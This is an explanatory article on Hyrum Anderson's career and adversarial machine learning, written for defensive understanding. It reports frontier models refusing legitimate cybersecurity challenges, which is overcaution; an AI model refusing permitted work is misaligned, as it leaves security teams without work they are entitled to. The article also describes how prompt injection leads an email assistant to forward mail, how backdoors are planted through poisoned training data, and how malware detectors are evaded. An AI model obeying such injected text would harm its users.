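# Hyrum Anderson on attacks against machine learning and the security of deployed AI

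## Anderson's career and the main kinds of attack on machine learning

Hyrum Anderson is an electrical engineer who works on adversarial machine learning, the study of deliberate attacks on machine learning systems and defences against them. A machine learning system learns its task from examples instead of following a programmer's rules. Companies use such systems to spot malware, filter email, check identities and answer questions in plain language. Anderson has spent about a decade looking for ways to break them, and he wrote the 2023 book *Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* with Ram Shankar Siva Kumar of Microsoft. He argues that models already in use are easy to subvert, and that ordinary security practice matters more than most research on making models robust would suggest. This practice includes deciding which data a system may access, limiting what it may do on its own and running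 routine tests.

### From signal processing to AI security

Anderson came to security from electrical engineering. He took bachelor's and master's degrees in the subject at Brigham Young University and a doctorate at the University of Washington, where he concentrated on signal processing and machine learning. In *A Day in the Life of a Microsoft Principal Architect*, a 2021 episode of Microsoft's Security Unlocked podcast, he called himself "a relative newcomer to security". He also recalled how he and his brothers, as boys, tried to get the password to the family computer. They taped a mirror to the ceiling to watch their father type, then put glue on the keys, and finally wrote a small program that recovered the keystrokes from the machine's memory.

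Anderson did research at MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Sandia National Laboratories, which both do defence work, before moving into commercial security. The Org's *Hyrum Anderson*, an entry on a website of organisation charts, dates his arrival at Sandia to 2010 and at the security firm Mandiant to 2014. In 2015 he became chief scientist of Endgame, which made anti-malware software. Around then he began studying what an attacker could do if he knew that an anti-malware product was a machine learning model, a question he has worked on since. The software company Elastic bought Endgame, and Anderson worked there in 2019 before joining Microsoft in 2020 as principal architect for trustworthy machine learning. In 2022 he moved to Robust Intelligence, a start-up that tested and protected AI models, and he was its chief technology officer by October 2023. The Org is a secondary source, but its Microsoft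 date fits Anderson's remark in June 2021 that he had joined about a year and a half earlier.

Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024, and Anderson's later biographies give him two different titles at Cisco. Cisco's *Hyrum Anderson* lists him as Director, Security and AI Engineering, above a list of articles that runs to August 2025. *Hyrum Anderson's Blog Posts*, from Cisco's subsidiary Splunk, lists him as senior director of AI and security. The more senior title is probably the newer one, but neither biography is dated, so his position in late 2026 is unclear.

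The biographies also differ on his role in Microsoft's AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems, with permission, to find weaknesses. Cisco says he "founded" the team, the Foresight Institute says in *Hyrum Anderson* that he "organized" it, and Splunk calls him a "founding member". Microsoft's podcasts present Siva Kumar as having the larger role. On the Afternoon Cyber Tea episode *AI* (2023), where Anderson also appeared, the Microsoft host Ann Johnson introduced Siva Kumar as the team's founder, and Siva Kumar recalled pitching the idea to colleagues in 2019. Anderson gave a similar account in 2021, saying that Siva Kumar had championed the work for several years and that "I joined to help him co-lead this effort".

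Even so, he was involved very early. In the first exercise he describes, he was the only machine learning specialist, working with the conventional red team of Azure, Microsoft's cloud business. Its members found the models and he broke them. "I was the red team", he told Security Unlocked of that period. Two of the biographies add that he chaired the team's governing board. The evidence therefore best supports "founding member", and does not support "founded" if that means he started the team alone.

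Outside his jobs, Anderson founded the Conference on Applied Machine Learning in Information Security (CAMLIS) with Keegan Hines and has served on its board since 2017. The big conferences included papers that applied machine learning to security, he said, but people doing that work had no meeting where they could discuss it in depth.

He also co-wrote *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a February 2018 report with 26 authors, led by Miles Brundage and Shahar Avin. It is mainly about people who use AI as a tool for harm, such as by writing convincing fraudulent emails in bulk, rather than people who attack AI systems. Anderson still had this concern in 2021, when he said he worried far more about human attackers who use machine learning to work at a larger scale than about an AI that does all the hacking on its own.

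### Evasion, poisoning, privacy attacks and prompt injection

Much of the common vocabulary for attacks on AI comes from AI 100-2, a report that Anderson co-wrote for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), sorts attacks from several hundred papers into a few types.

Evasion means changing an input so that a trained model misjudges it. According to US prosecutors, a New Jersey man wore various wigs to get fake driving licences past the face recognition service ID.me, as part of a $2.5 million unemployment fraud. Researchers usually calculate the change mathematically. Given an image *x* that a model *f* labels correctly, and a wrong label *t* that the attacker wants, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ that makes *f*(*x* + δ) = *t*. The change is often too small for a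 person to see. To find it, the attacker follows the gradient, which shows which small input changes most alter the model's output. Calculating the gradient requires knowledge of the model's internals.

An attacker without that knowledge can still mount a black-box attack, in which he sees only the system's answers. He can send the system a series of inputs, called queries, and estimate the gradient from how the scores change. Recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. He can also train a substitute model, develop an attack against it, and try the result on the real target. This often succeeds, apparently because models trained for the same task draw similar boundaries between their categories. Keeping a model secret is therefore a weak defence, as Siva Kumar stressed on Afternoon Cyber Tea.

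Anderson doubts that many criminals use algorithmic methods to attack machine learning. He told Security Unlocked in 2021 that people who want to post banned material try variations until one gets past the moderation filter, often without knowing that the filter is a machine learning model. He had not seen algorithmic methods in wide use outside laboratories, because guessing was easier. He expected attackers to adopt them once defenders had blocked the easier methods, but would not say whether that would take one year or five.

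Poisoning happens earlier, during training. The attacker corrupts the training data so that the resulting model misbehaves. Gmail's spam filter kept learning from new mail, so around 2016 senders of malicious email tried to retrain it with millions of messages so that later ones would get through. A subtler version plants a backdoor. The attacker adds a small mark to some training images and gives them all the same false label, and the model learns to connect the mark with the label. The model performs normally on images without the mark, which makes the tampering hard to notice in routine tests.

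Privacy attacks extract information that a model's owner did not mean to release. If a hospital trains a model on the records of patients with a rare disease, anyone who can establish that a person's record was in the training data learns that the person has the disease. Training lowers a model's error on the examples it learns from, so in the simplest test the attacker measures the model's error on the record and concludes that it was in the training data if the error is below a threshold, such as the average error on training examples. Other privacy attacks try to reconstruct a working copy of the model from its answers.

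Prompt injection is an attack specific to language models, in which text makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The attacker can type the text in directly or hide it in something the model reads. For example, an email assistant might open a message containing a hidden instruction to forward other messages to a stranger. This weakness comes from the models' design, because they receive instructions and data through the same channel and nothing firmly separates instructions from the text the model is meant to process. Vassilev and colleagues compare prompt injection to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. When the instruction is hidden, the victim is often the user.

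### What NIST's taxonomy sorts, and what it leaves open

The report classifies each attack by the type of system, the stage at which it occurs, and the attacker's goal, capabilities and knowledge. It lists three goals for attacks on predictive AI systems, such as spam filters and malware detectors.

An availability attack stops other people from getting timely, reliable use of the system. In 2008, researchers did this to a spam filter by feeding it junk messages packed with words from legitimate mail. The filter came to treat those words as signs of spam, and its false positive rate, the share of harmless messages it wrongly flagged, rose until the filter was not worth using. An integrity attack makes the system produce the wrong answer the attacker wants, as the wigs did. A privacy attack leaks restricted information about the training data or the model.

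Generative AI, which produces content such as text and images, adds misuse as a fourth goal. The attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output, for example to obtain harmful instructions that the model would normally refuse to give. A prompt that does this is usually called a jailbreak. The category makes little sense for a spam filter, which has no dangerous ability to unlock. The subjects of AI 100-2 and the 2018 report overlap in misuse, since the attacker defeats the model's protections in order to use the model against somebody else.

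An attacker's goal should be classified separately from the technique, because one technique can serve several goals. The concealed instruction in the email could make the assistant spend a long time on a pointless task (availability), summarise a message falsely (integrity) or pass on private mail (privacy). A defender who classifies all three only as "prompt injection" has not yet considered what could be lost.

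Oprea and Vassilev (2023) published the first draft of *Adversarial Machine Learning* in March 2023. Anderson and Alie Fordyce, then both at Robust Intelligence, had joined them as authors by the first finished edition (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024), which came out in January 2024. The March 2025 edition added Xander Davies of the UK AI Security Institute and Maia Hamin of the US AI Safety Institute. All six authors are credited with equal contributions, so no passage can be attributed to Anderson in particular.

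Most of the changes between the two editions concern generative AI. The 2024 edition already had a fourth category for it, called "abuse"; the 2025 edition renames the category "misuse" and covers it at greater length. The 2025 edition also adds a section on agents, which are programs that let a language model take actions such as browsing the web or running code, and another on benchmarks for measuring how vulnerable models are. An index now gives every attack a code, such as NISTAML.018 for direct prompt injection. Vassilev (2025), in *AI Risk and Threat Taxonomy*, expected the codes to help companies build products that check compliance. Other new sections cover evasion and poisoning outside the laboratory. They are short and mostly describe crude methods, such as wigs, masks, cropped or blurred images, and floods of email. These sections fit Anderson's argument fairly well, and their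 account of phishing comes from a paper he co-wrote.

The report gives a pessimistic account of defences. No widely used machine learning algorithm has a security proof like those in cryptography, so people adopt defences because they seem to work, and they often stop working. One team got past 10 published methods for detecting manipulated inputs, and another broke 13 defences by designing attacks to fit each one. Vassilev and colleagues identify three defences against evasion that have held up better, though each has limitations. Adversarial training trains the model on manipulated examples with their correct labels, and usually reduces accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times and takes the most common answer, which gives a provable guarantee, but only for some inputs and against changes up to a certain size. Formal verification proves mathematically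 that a model's answer will not change, but does not yet scale to large models.

Differential privacy, the main protection for training data, does have a proof. It adds noise to a computation so that including or leaving out any one person's record changes the probability of any result by at most a factor of e^ε. A smaller ε means more privacy but requires more noise, and too much noise makes the result useless, so organisations often choose a large ε. The 2020 US census release used an ε of 19.61, which under the pure form of the definition would allow a factor of roughly 300 million. Actual leakage may be far lower than this worst-case bound, but a bound this loose guarantees little privacy.

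A theoretical result about language models looks even worse: if a model has any probability of behaving in some unwanted way, then some prompt exists that will bring the behaviour out. Training that makes the behaviour rarer without eliminating it doesn't remove that prompt. Vassilev told an audience that results of this kind make security "intractable", but the report he led supports a narrower claim. A prompt may exist and still take more effort to find than most attackers will put in, so testing before release remains worthwhile. The report recommends that designers assume the model can and will produce malicious output when attackers have access to it, and restrict what that output can affect.

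Anderson gives similar advice. He has called system-level measures "every bit as important" as preventing poisoning or evasion, and he said on Security Unlocked that AI should not become "its own security department". Part of his reasoning is that nobody quite knows how to patch a model. Engineers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software by correcting the faulty lines, but he calls even the meaning of a patch for a trained model "a really gnarly issue".

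In a post that he and Fordyce published for Cisco, Anderson says that a catalogue of attacks on models, like the one he helped write in AI 100-2, organises what people know about attackers' methods, capabilities and objectives. He adds that it also helps over time by "improving communication and collaboration in a field that's moving very quickly". This seems right as far as it goes, because security staff and machine learning researchers have long used different words for the same things, and a shared code for an attack makes it easier to report one or to ask a supplier about it. But AI 100-2 does not rank attacks by how often they happen or how much damage they do, so someone who worked through its index in order could spend a whole budget on attacks that no criminal has yet needed to use. It also leaves attacks on the surrounding computers and networks to other standards, and deliberately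 does not address how an organisation should decide what to deploy.

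## Machine learning as a security tool: malware detectors and specialised language models

Endgame's software had to decide whether a program file was malicious before anyone opened it. Anderson's research there covered both building and evading malware detectors. More recently, he has argued that small models built for security work serve companies better than general-purpose language models. The malware research helps in judging that argument, because a detector can score very well in tests and still overwhelm its users with false alarms.

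### How a detector judges a file without running it

A Windows program file has a standard layout, with headers that describe the file followed by sections of code and data. A static detector examines the file without running it and converts it to a list of numbers called features. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) represents each file with 2,351 such numbers, including ones that record the outside functions the program calls, the names and sizes of its sections, how often each byte value occurs, and how many web addresses appear in its text.

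A model then learns from labelled files which combinations of features tend to occur in malware. The model Anderson and Roth published consists of 100 small decision trees. Each tree is a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about the features, and each corrects errors left by the trees before it. Together they give a file a score between 0 and 1, and the detector raises an alarm if the score passes a threshold its designers chose.

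Designers usually set this threshold high, because nearly all the files on a customer's computers are harmless. Suppose a detector catches 90% of malware and has a false positive rate of 1%, and a company scans 1,000,000 harmless files and 100 malicious ones. The detector raises 0.90 × 100 = 90 true alarms and 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000 false ones, so an analyst has to check about 112 alarms for each piece of malware found. At a stricter threshold, Anderson and Roth's model caught 93% of malware with a false positive rate of 0.1%. On the same files, that would mean 93 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, which is still more than ten false alarms for each true one.

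A high threshold also helps attackers. They only have to bring their malware's score below it, which they can do even if the file still looks quite suspicious.

### The EMBER dataset

Before EMBER, researchers had no large public collection of harmless and malicious files on which to compare detectors. Copyright prevents people from sharing many harmless programs, and sharing malware is risky. Anderson and Roth avoided both problems by publishing the features of 1.1 million files instead of the files themselves, along with code to extract the same features from new files. The test files date from later months than the training files, so a model must classify newer software than it was trained on, as a real detector does.

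Anderson and Roth also ran an older free detector from Adobe on their test files, and it wrongly flagged 53% of the harmless ones. Adobe's harmless training examples had come largely from Windows, and other researchers had suggested that the model had learned to separate Windows components from everything else. The high error rate fits that explanation, though Anderson and Roth noted that the model might simply have been out of date.

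Their own decision trees, with default settings, detected 98.2% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. MalConv, a deep neural network that works on a file's raw bytes and needs no hand-chosen features, detected 97.3%. MalConv had about 100 times as many adjustable parameters and took ten days to train on two graphics processors. The trees took three hours to train, after 20 hours of preparing the features on a laptop.

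Both scores probably overstate how well the detectors perform. Anderson and Roth labelled files using VirusTotal, a website that scans uploaded files with dozens of antivirus products. They labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 products flagged it, and harmless only if none did. They called the resulting dataset, which left out ambiguous files, relatively "easy".

### An automated attack on a malware detector

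Anderson had already experimented with training an attacker and a detector against each other in *DeepDGA* (Anderson, Woodbridge and Filar, 2016). Malware often contacts its operators through web addresses that a program generates. *DeepDGA* trained one network to invent plausible addresses and another to detect them, to see whether the invented addresses could help train other detectors. According to the *Comprehensive Survey on Adversarial Examples in Cybersecurity* (2024), a separate detector caught fewer of the invented addresses after each round of training, though the decline levelled off after three.

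Program files are harder to work with than web addresses because a careless change can stop a program from running. Anderson, Kharkar and colleagues (2018) addressed this problem in *Learning to Evade Static PE Machine Learning Malware Models via Reinforcement Learning*, using a free tool called gym-malware. Anderson's co-authors were Bobby Filar and Phil Roth of Endgame and Anant Kharkar and David Evans of the University of Virginia. Their attacking program learned by trial and error which file changes would turn a verdict of "malicious" into "benign". It received a reward for each success and gradually favoured the choices that had earned them.

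This was a black-box attack in which the detector returned only its verdict, not a score. The detector was a set of decision trees with the same rates as in the false-alarm example, 1% false positives and 90% detection. The attacking program could make up to ten changes to a file and had 50,000 changes in total to learn from. The researchers trained it separately on four groups of malware, then tested it on up to 200 files per group that had not been used to train either the program or the detector. The program had one advantage, a summary of each file built from features like those malware detectors commonly use, and the researchers expected lower success rates in practice.

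Training the program added very little. On a general collection of malware, the trained program evaded the detector with 24% of files, and random changes did so with 23%. The figures were 12% and 9% for ransomware, 10% and 9% for a virus called Virut, and 19% and 18% for a piece of adware called BrowseFox. Each group had about 200 files, so one percentage point is about two files. The researchers also uploaded altered files to VirusTotal, and in three of the four groups the randomly changed files had fewer detections than those from the trained program. The experiment is therefore better evidence that detectors had blind spots than that attackers needed machine learning to find them. This fits Anderson's later remark that attackers mostly guess because guessing is easier.

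The researchers then tried to close the blind spots by adding 1,543 evasive ransomware files to the detector's training data and retraining it. When they repeated the attack, evasion fell from 12% to 8%, which they described as a drop of 33%. On 200 files, that is a fall from about 24 files to 16. If the two tests were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(0.12 × 0.88/200 + 0.08 × 0.92/200), or about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the improvement would then run from about −2 to +10 points, and chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 18% of the time. Both tests used the same held-out files, so a file-by-file comparison might give a clearer answer, but the researchers reported only the totals.

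Anderson and colleagues reported two other weaknesses. They had chosen changes that should leave a program working, but when they ran ten of the altered files, only eight still worked. Their editing tool also left recognisable traces, such as odd section names. A detector retrained on the altered files might therefore learn to spot the tool's edits instead of malware, and a defender could in effect poison their own training data.

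The experiment is now mainly of historical interest. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) describes a later tool, MalwareTotal, that also learns by trial and error. Its developers report that it evades an EMBER model about 99% of the time and two commercial antivirus products more than 90% of the time.

### What EMBER2024 changed

EMBER became a standard benchmark, with more than 600 citations by 2025, and was used in contests such as the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition. By then its files were years out of date. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024. Robert Joyce of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton is the lead author, and Anderson and Roth are among the other seven. The dataset covers Android, Linux and PDF files and three kinds of Windows program.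 It supports seven tasks, including identifying which family a piece of malware belongs to.

The most useful addition is a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal missed at first. A new set of decision trees detected 94.48% of the malware in the ordinary test files at a false positive rate of 1%, but did much worse on the challenge set. Joyce and colleagues scored the trees on both how much malware they found and how many of their alarms were correct, with 1 being perfect. They scored 0.997 on the ordinary files and 0.57 when the challenge files replaced the ordinary malware.

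Part of that fall comes from the mix of files. The ordinary test has equal numbers of harmless and malicious files, while the challenge test has about 48 harmless files for each malicious one, so false alarms count for more. But the researchers also tested the detector on 2,709 files from malware families absent from the training data. These were even rarer among the harmless files, and the detector still scored 0.90. The challenge files are therefore much harder to detect, and a detector's score on ordinary malware is a poor guide to how well it will detect them.

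### Anderson's case for small security models

Companies have begun to use language models to help investigate the alerts that detectors produce. In *Swiss Army LLMs Won’t Protect You. Purpose-Built Cybersecurity AI Will*, an article for Splunk, Anderson argues that general-purpose models are a poor choice for this work. He says that they are too slow and expensive, that many companies cannot send sensitive logs to an outside provider, and that a model with one narrow job is more predictable and easier to test. He also considers them too inaccurate, writing that "today's LLMs deliver approximately 80% accuracy".

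Anderson gives no source for the 80% and does not name a task or a model. The article is undated but cites a 2025 Splunk survey, so he wrote it in 2025 or later. Models have improved so much since then that "today's LLMs" could mean very different things. Accuracy is also a poor measure when attacks are rare. In the example of the million harmless files, a detector that never raised an alarm would be 99.99% accurate.

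He also has a commercial interest in the question. His "prime example" of a purpose-built model is Foundation-Sec-8B, which belongs to his employer, Cisco, and which Splunk promotes for use with its products.

His argument is strongest for models that do a single job. *Defending at Machine Speed* reports Fetterman's 2025 test for Splunk, which compared ways to identify malicious scripts in PowerShell, a Windows tool for automating administrative work. Llama 3, a general model with 8 billion parameters, classified 86% of the scripts correctly. Six labelled examples in the prompt raised this to 92%, and looking up similar known scripts raised it to 93%. A small model trained only for this task reached 99% and took microseconds per script, compared with most of a second for Llama 3.

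Fetterman did not test any frontier models, the most capable available. Judging by his figures, the 99% model wrongly flagged about 1% of harmless scripts, which would cause too many false alarms, as in the malware example. The best performer was a simple classifier, closer to EMBER's decision trees than to Foundation-Sec-8B. He considered Foundation-Sec-8B useful for general security work but less suited to this task.

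*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025) describes Foundation-Sec-8B, a language model for cybersecurity as a whole. Anderson is one of the report's 18 authors. The team made the model by training Meta's Llama 3.1-8B further on about 5 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of security text. They tested its knowledge on three multiple-choice exams and on root-cause mapping, in which a model reads the description of a software flaw and names the type of mistake behind it.

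| Model | CTIBench multiple choice | CTIBench root cause | CyberMetric | SecBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-8B | 62.3% | 63.0% | 84.8% | 73.5% |
| Foundation-Sec-8B | 66.2% | 72.0% | 84.8% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.0% | 65.9% | 88.9% | 80.0% |
| Llama 3.1-70B | 67.8% | 70.9% | 91.8% | 83.2% |
| SecGemini | 86.3% | 86.1% | – | – |

The extra training clearly helped with root causes, where Foundation-Sec-8B beat GPT-4o-mini, a small general model from OpenAI, and narrowly beat a Llama model almost nine times its size. It trailed GPT-4o-mini on the other three tests, narrowly on one, and on two it did no better than the Llama model it started from. Foundation-Sec-8B's prompts included five worked examples before each question, while GPT-4o-mini's included none. SecGemini, another security model, was far ahead, but Google built it on a much more capable general model and gave it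 access to live threat information. These results support training on security text, but they do not show that a small specialised model beats a strong general one.

They also give little information about handling alerts, which Cisco was then only piloting. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025), which does not list Anderson as an author, presented a chat version of the model. It found that common security benchmarks under-represent security operations, the subject of Anderson's article. A later version that reasons before answering outperformed other models built on Llama 3.1-8B on eight of ten benchmarks, according to the *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026).

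### Frontier models on alerts and on attacks

Anderson's 80% is roughly right for an older small model and too low for a frontier one, at least in a small test of telling real alerts from false ones. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-4o-mini judged 75% of one set of 100 alerts correctly and 51% of another set of 35. GPT-5 scored 98% and 97%, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet 96% and 89%. GPT-5 raised no false alarms on 80 harmless alerts, but a model that wrongly flags nearly 4% of harmless alerts on average could do the same by luck, so the result does not show whether GPT-5 is good enough for daily use.

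How a team organises an investigation can matter as much as which model it chooses. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) compared several procedures using GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts. With a plain prompt, the model caught 47 of 94 alerts about attackers scanning WordPress sites. With a more structured investigation, it caught 93, at about 11 cents per alert. At that price, investigating the 10,090 alarms in the malware example would cost about $1,100, while examining all one million files would cost about $110,000.

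Anderson is right that a large model is too expensive and slow to examine every event. A cheap detector can screen events first, but it can miss kinds of attack that were absent from its training data. In *Escalate or Close*, Kisielewicz, Kędziora and Nguyen (2026) tested this arrangement on web requests. They trained a small model on several kinds of attack but left out path traversal, in which the attacker asks a website for files it should not reveal. Over ten training runs, the model gave between 37% and 60% of path traversal attacks less than a 5% chance of being malicious. When the training data included path traversal, the model passed nearly all of these attacks on for closer examination.

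Two general-purpose models designed for quick yes-or-no decisions, Jev and Clef, did better. When allowed to pass on at most 5% of harmless requests, they passed on at least 97.6% of every kind of attack. Their undisclosed training data may have included these published attacks, so the comparison could overstate their performance. Still, such models answer within a few hundred milliseconds, which weakens Anderson's assumption that a general model has to be slow.

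Some of the best evidence for using general models in longer investigations comes from *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), by Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, three of Foundation-Sec-8B's authors. They used a Splunk exercise in which an investigator searches a company's logs to reconstruct a website defacement and a ransomware attack. Claude Opus 4.8 earned 93.9% of the points, at about 31 cents per question, and GPT-5.6 Terra earned 92.1%. The scores may partly reflect memory, because the exercise has been public for years and they warn that some models could answer many of the questions without seeing the logs. They did not test Foundation-Sec-8B.

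Some general models fail at finding and exploiting flaws because they refuse the task. On a set of 39 hacking challenges, Kassianik and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 solved 94.1%, while Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106. In the defensive exercise, Fable 5 refused only 5 times in 93 and Sol not at all. *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026) argues for specialised models partly because of such refusals, reporting that GPT-5.4 refused exploitation tasks in two or three of every five runs. The researchers were testing models they had trained themselves, starting from an open model ten times the size of Foundation-Sec-8B.

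Refusals give security teams a good reason to want a model they control, but it need not be a specialised one. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight general model, refused none of the 117 attempts and solved 86.4% of the challenges. A company could run it on its own computers and keep its logs private, although Anderson considers the computing costs of hosting large general models prohibitive.

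## Why organisations leave machine learning systems exposed

A company that installs a malware detector expects someone to try to evade it, but most machine learning models do other jobs, and their owners give little thought to attack. Anderson complained of this in February 2021 at Enigma, a security conference, drawing on the work of Microsoft's red team. In *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021) counted more than 2,300 papers on adversarial machine learning in six years but said the resulting tools often did not suit businesses.

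In Anderson's experience, most of the protection models had came from ordinary access control and permissions, which determine who can reach a model, its training data and the computers it runs on. Outside of security products, he found little awareness that anyone might attack a model, and he rated the standard of protection as "nearly zero".

### The survey behind "almost 90%"

Anderson also told the conference that almost 90% of companies and government bodies were not equipped to protect their models. The figure comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020), for which a team of eight at Microsoft, not including Anderson, interviewed developers and security staff at 28 organisations. In the introduction they report that 25 of the 28 (89%) lacked the right tools. In the results they give 22 of 25 (88%), because three government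 organisations did not answer the question satisfactorily. Only four government organisations took part, so in the second count the claim about government is based on just one.

The sample was small and far from random. Ten of the organisations were cybersecurity firms, none was a start-up, and most were based in the United States or Europe. Since security firms probably think about attacks more than most companies do, the figure for business as a whole could well be higher.

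Other answers help explain why so little happened. All 28 organisations said the security of their AI mattered to the business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it and only five had a working knowledge of the subject. One analyst worried more about targeted phishing and ordinary malware, and said attacks on models looked "futuristic". Many security analysts assumed that the makers of popular machine learning toolkits had already hardened them against attack, and some customers of cloud AI services expected the provider to handle security.

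Later studies found similar neglect. According to *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026), Boenisch and colleagues questioned 72 practitioners and concluded that the practitioners put functionality first and knew little about the threats. Sun and colleagues examined mobile apps in 2021 and found that 41% of those using machine learning left their models unprotected.

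### A catalogue of attacks and a tool for testing

Siva Kumar and colleagues wanted security staff to have a shared catalogue of attacks on machine learning. Security staff already had one for conventional hacking, called ATT&CK, which is kept by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation in the United States. In October 2020 Microsoft and MITRE released the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix, which uses the same format, with contributions from 11 organisations including IBM, Nvidia and Bosch. Its first entries were attacks that Microsoft and MITRE had confirmed would work against systems in real use, whereas AI 100-2 draws mainly on research papers. The catalogue, now called the *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems* (ATLAS), lists Anderson among a dozen contributors from Microsoft.

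In May 2021, Microsoft released Counterfit, a free, open-source tool that automates attacks so that a company can try them on its own models. Will Pearce, a member of the red team Anderson led, first built it for himself. Redmondmag's *Microsoft Counterfit Tool* (2021) announced Anderson as a speaker at a webinar about it. That December, Microsoft updated the tool and published a framework for assessing the security risks of AI, in *Best practices for AI security risk management* (2021). It is unclear whether Microsoft still maintains Counterfit.

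Anderson promoted Counterfit, a tool that measures risk, a month before he told Security Unlocked that attackers were not using algorithmic methods. He explained this by distinguishing risk, a weakness that somebody could exploit, from threat, which is somebody exploiting it. He saw risk "everywhere", but threats only in niches such as fraud and content moderation. He thought companies should start managing the risk early, as part of their normal security and compliance work. But he considered products to detect algorithmic attacks premature, because a company that bought one would be "guessing at a defense for an attack that doesn't exist".

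### The book's warning

*Not with a Bug, But with a Sticker* emphasises the danger more. Its first chapter, *Do You Want to Be Part of the Future?*, opens with the researcher Ivan Evtimov in a Seattle park, holding a stop sign with two odd stickers on it. A passer-by would have taken them for graffiti, but they changed how an AI system read the sign. Siva Kumar and Anderson warn that the problem could cast doubt on recent advances in computer science if nobody deals with it.

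They devote a chapter to why models are hard to defend, where they argue that secrecy has limited benefit, and another to the economics of security, including who benefits from it. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a separate work by Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), gives an example of how incentives can go wrong. Suppose ransomware gets past a detector and the customer pays the ransom. The detector's maker usually loses very little, because its contract protects it. The customer bears the loss, but only the maker can improve the detector.

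The final chapter, *The Big One*, begins with a warning from 1998, when seven members of L0pht, a Boston hacker group, appeared before a US Senate committee under their aliases. The chairman asked them to confirm that they could make the internet unusable nationwide within 30 minutes. One heading in the chapter is "Waiting for the Big One", and another repeats the analyst's remark that attacks on models look futuristic.

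Software's history after that hearing supports the comparison. Siva Kumar and colleagues recount that Microsoft changed its security practices only after Code Red, a 2001 worm that exploited a single faulty line of code in its web server. In 2002 it stopped developing new software for two months to fix known flaws, and then required security checks throughout development. Reported vulnerabilities fell by 45% between Windows XP and Windows Vista, and by 91% between two versions of its database software. Siva Kumar and colleagues want a similar routine for machine learning, with automated attacks before release, logs that security staff can read, a system for numbering and scoring flaws, and a plan for responding to incidents.

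The comparison with Code Red is limited, though, because a stickered sign affects only the vehicles that pass it, while Code Red spread across many machines running the same faulty code. Microsoft could also correct the faulty line, but nobody has an equally simple repair for a model. Predictions of disaster have also been wrong before. The research firm Gartner forecast that 30% of cyberattacks in 2022 would involve poisoned training data, stolen models or manipulated inputs. In August of that year, Apruzzese and colleagues searched a public database of more than 1,600 AI failures and found two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning".

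### What phishers and spammers face

*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* grew out of a July 2022 seminar at Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany, where people from industry kept objecting that "real attackers guess". To test the objection, the researchers obtained records from a security company whose detector assesses web pages by their appearance. In one month the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages and returned uncertain results for 9,174, which it passed to human analysts.

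Two of the researchers looked through about 4,600 of these pages and stopped when they found 100 that might be deliberate attempts at evasion. Most of the others had confused the detector for more ordinary reasons, such as a new logo that was missing from its training data. The tricks in the 100 suspicious pages were simple, and many pages used more than one. Phishers changed the style of the company's name in 25, blurred the logo in 23 and cropped images in 20. Spammers have used such methods for decades to stop software reading text in pictures.

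This is good evidence that crude tricks work. It is much weaker evidence that phishers do not use gradients, because a successful gradient attack would probably lead the detector to classify a page as harmless with high confidence, so the page would never reach the uncertain pile. The researchers also judged screenshots by eye, and the changes in a gradient attack can be too small to see.

Their account of Facebook, which one of them knew from working at its parent company Meta, gives a better reason why attackers might not bother. A research paper typically imagines one model that examines a post and immediately allows or blocks it. A spammer on Facebook has to get through four layers:

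1. The automation layer looks for scripts and bots, and so blocks anyone who sends many queries in a short time.
2. The access layer checks whether the account is fake or stolen.
3. The activity layer looks for behaviour unlike a normal user's, such as posting very fast.
4. The application layer examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

The deep neural networks that researchers like to attack are used mostly in the last layer of Facebook's defences. A blocked spammer cannot tell which layer caught him, and Facebook may respond by banning him, removing the post, setting him a puzzle to prove he is human, or waiting. This unreliable feedback makes it hard to estimate a gradient from queries. A patient spammer who posted rarely and behaved like everyone else might get past the activity layer, but each post earns so little that few would find it worthwhile.

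Part of this protection depends on the attacker's ignorance, which is in tension with the book's warning about secrecy. According to an anonymous reviewer of the paper, it is reasonable to build a defence that withstands someone who can only send queries, but unreasonable to rely on one that fails as soon as the attacker learns how it works. Facebook's limits on automated traffic and fake accounts would still hinder a spammer who knew about them.

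### Counting labour as well as queries

Researchers often measure the effort a black-box attack takes by counting its queries. Apruzzese and colleagues questioned this measure using the Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition, which Anderson had sponsored for several years with Zoltan Balazs. Contestants disguise malicious files or pages so that machine learning detectors don't flag them.

In the 2020 malware contest, the winning defenders had planned for attackers who would learn from repeated queries, and their detector stopped 77% of the malware submitted. The winning attackers got all 50 of their malware files past every detector by hiding each one inside another program. Neither their method nor Anderson's gym-malware required gradients.

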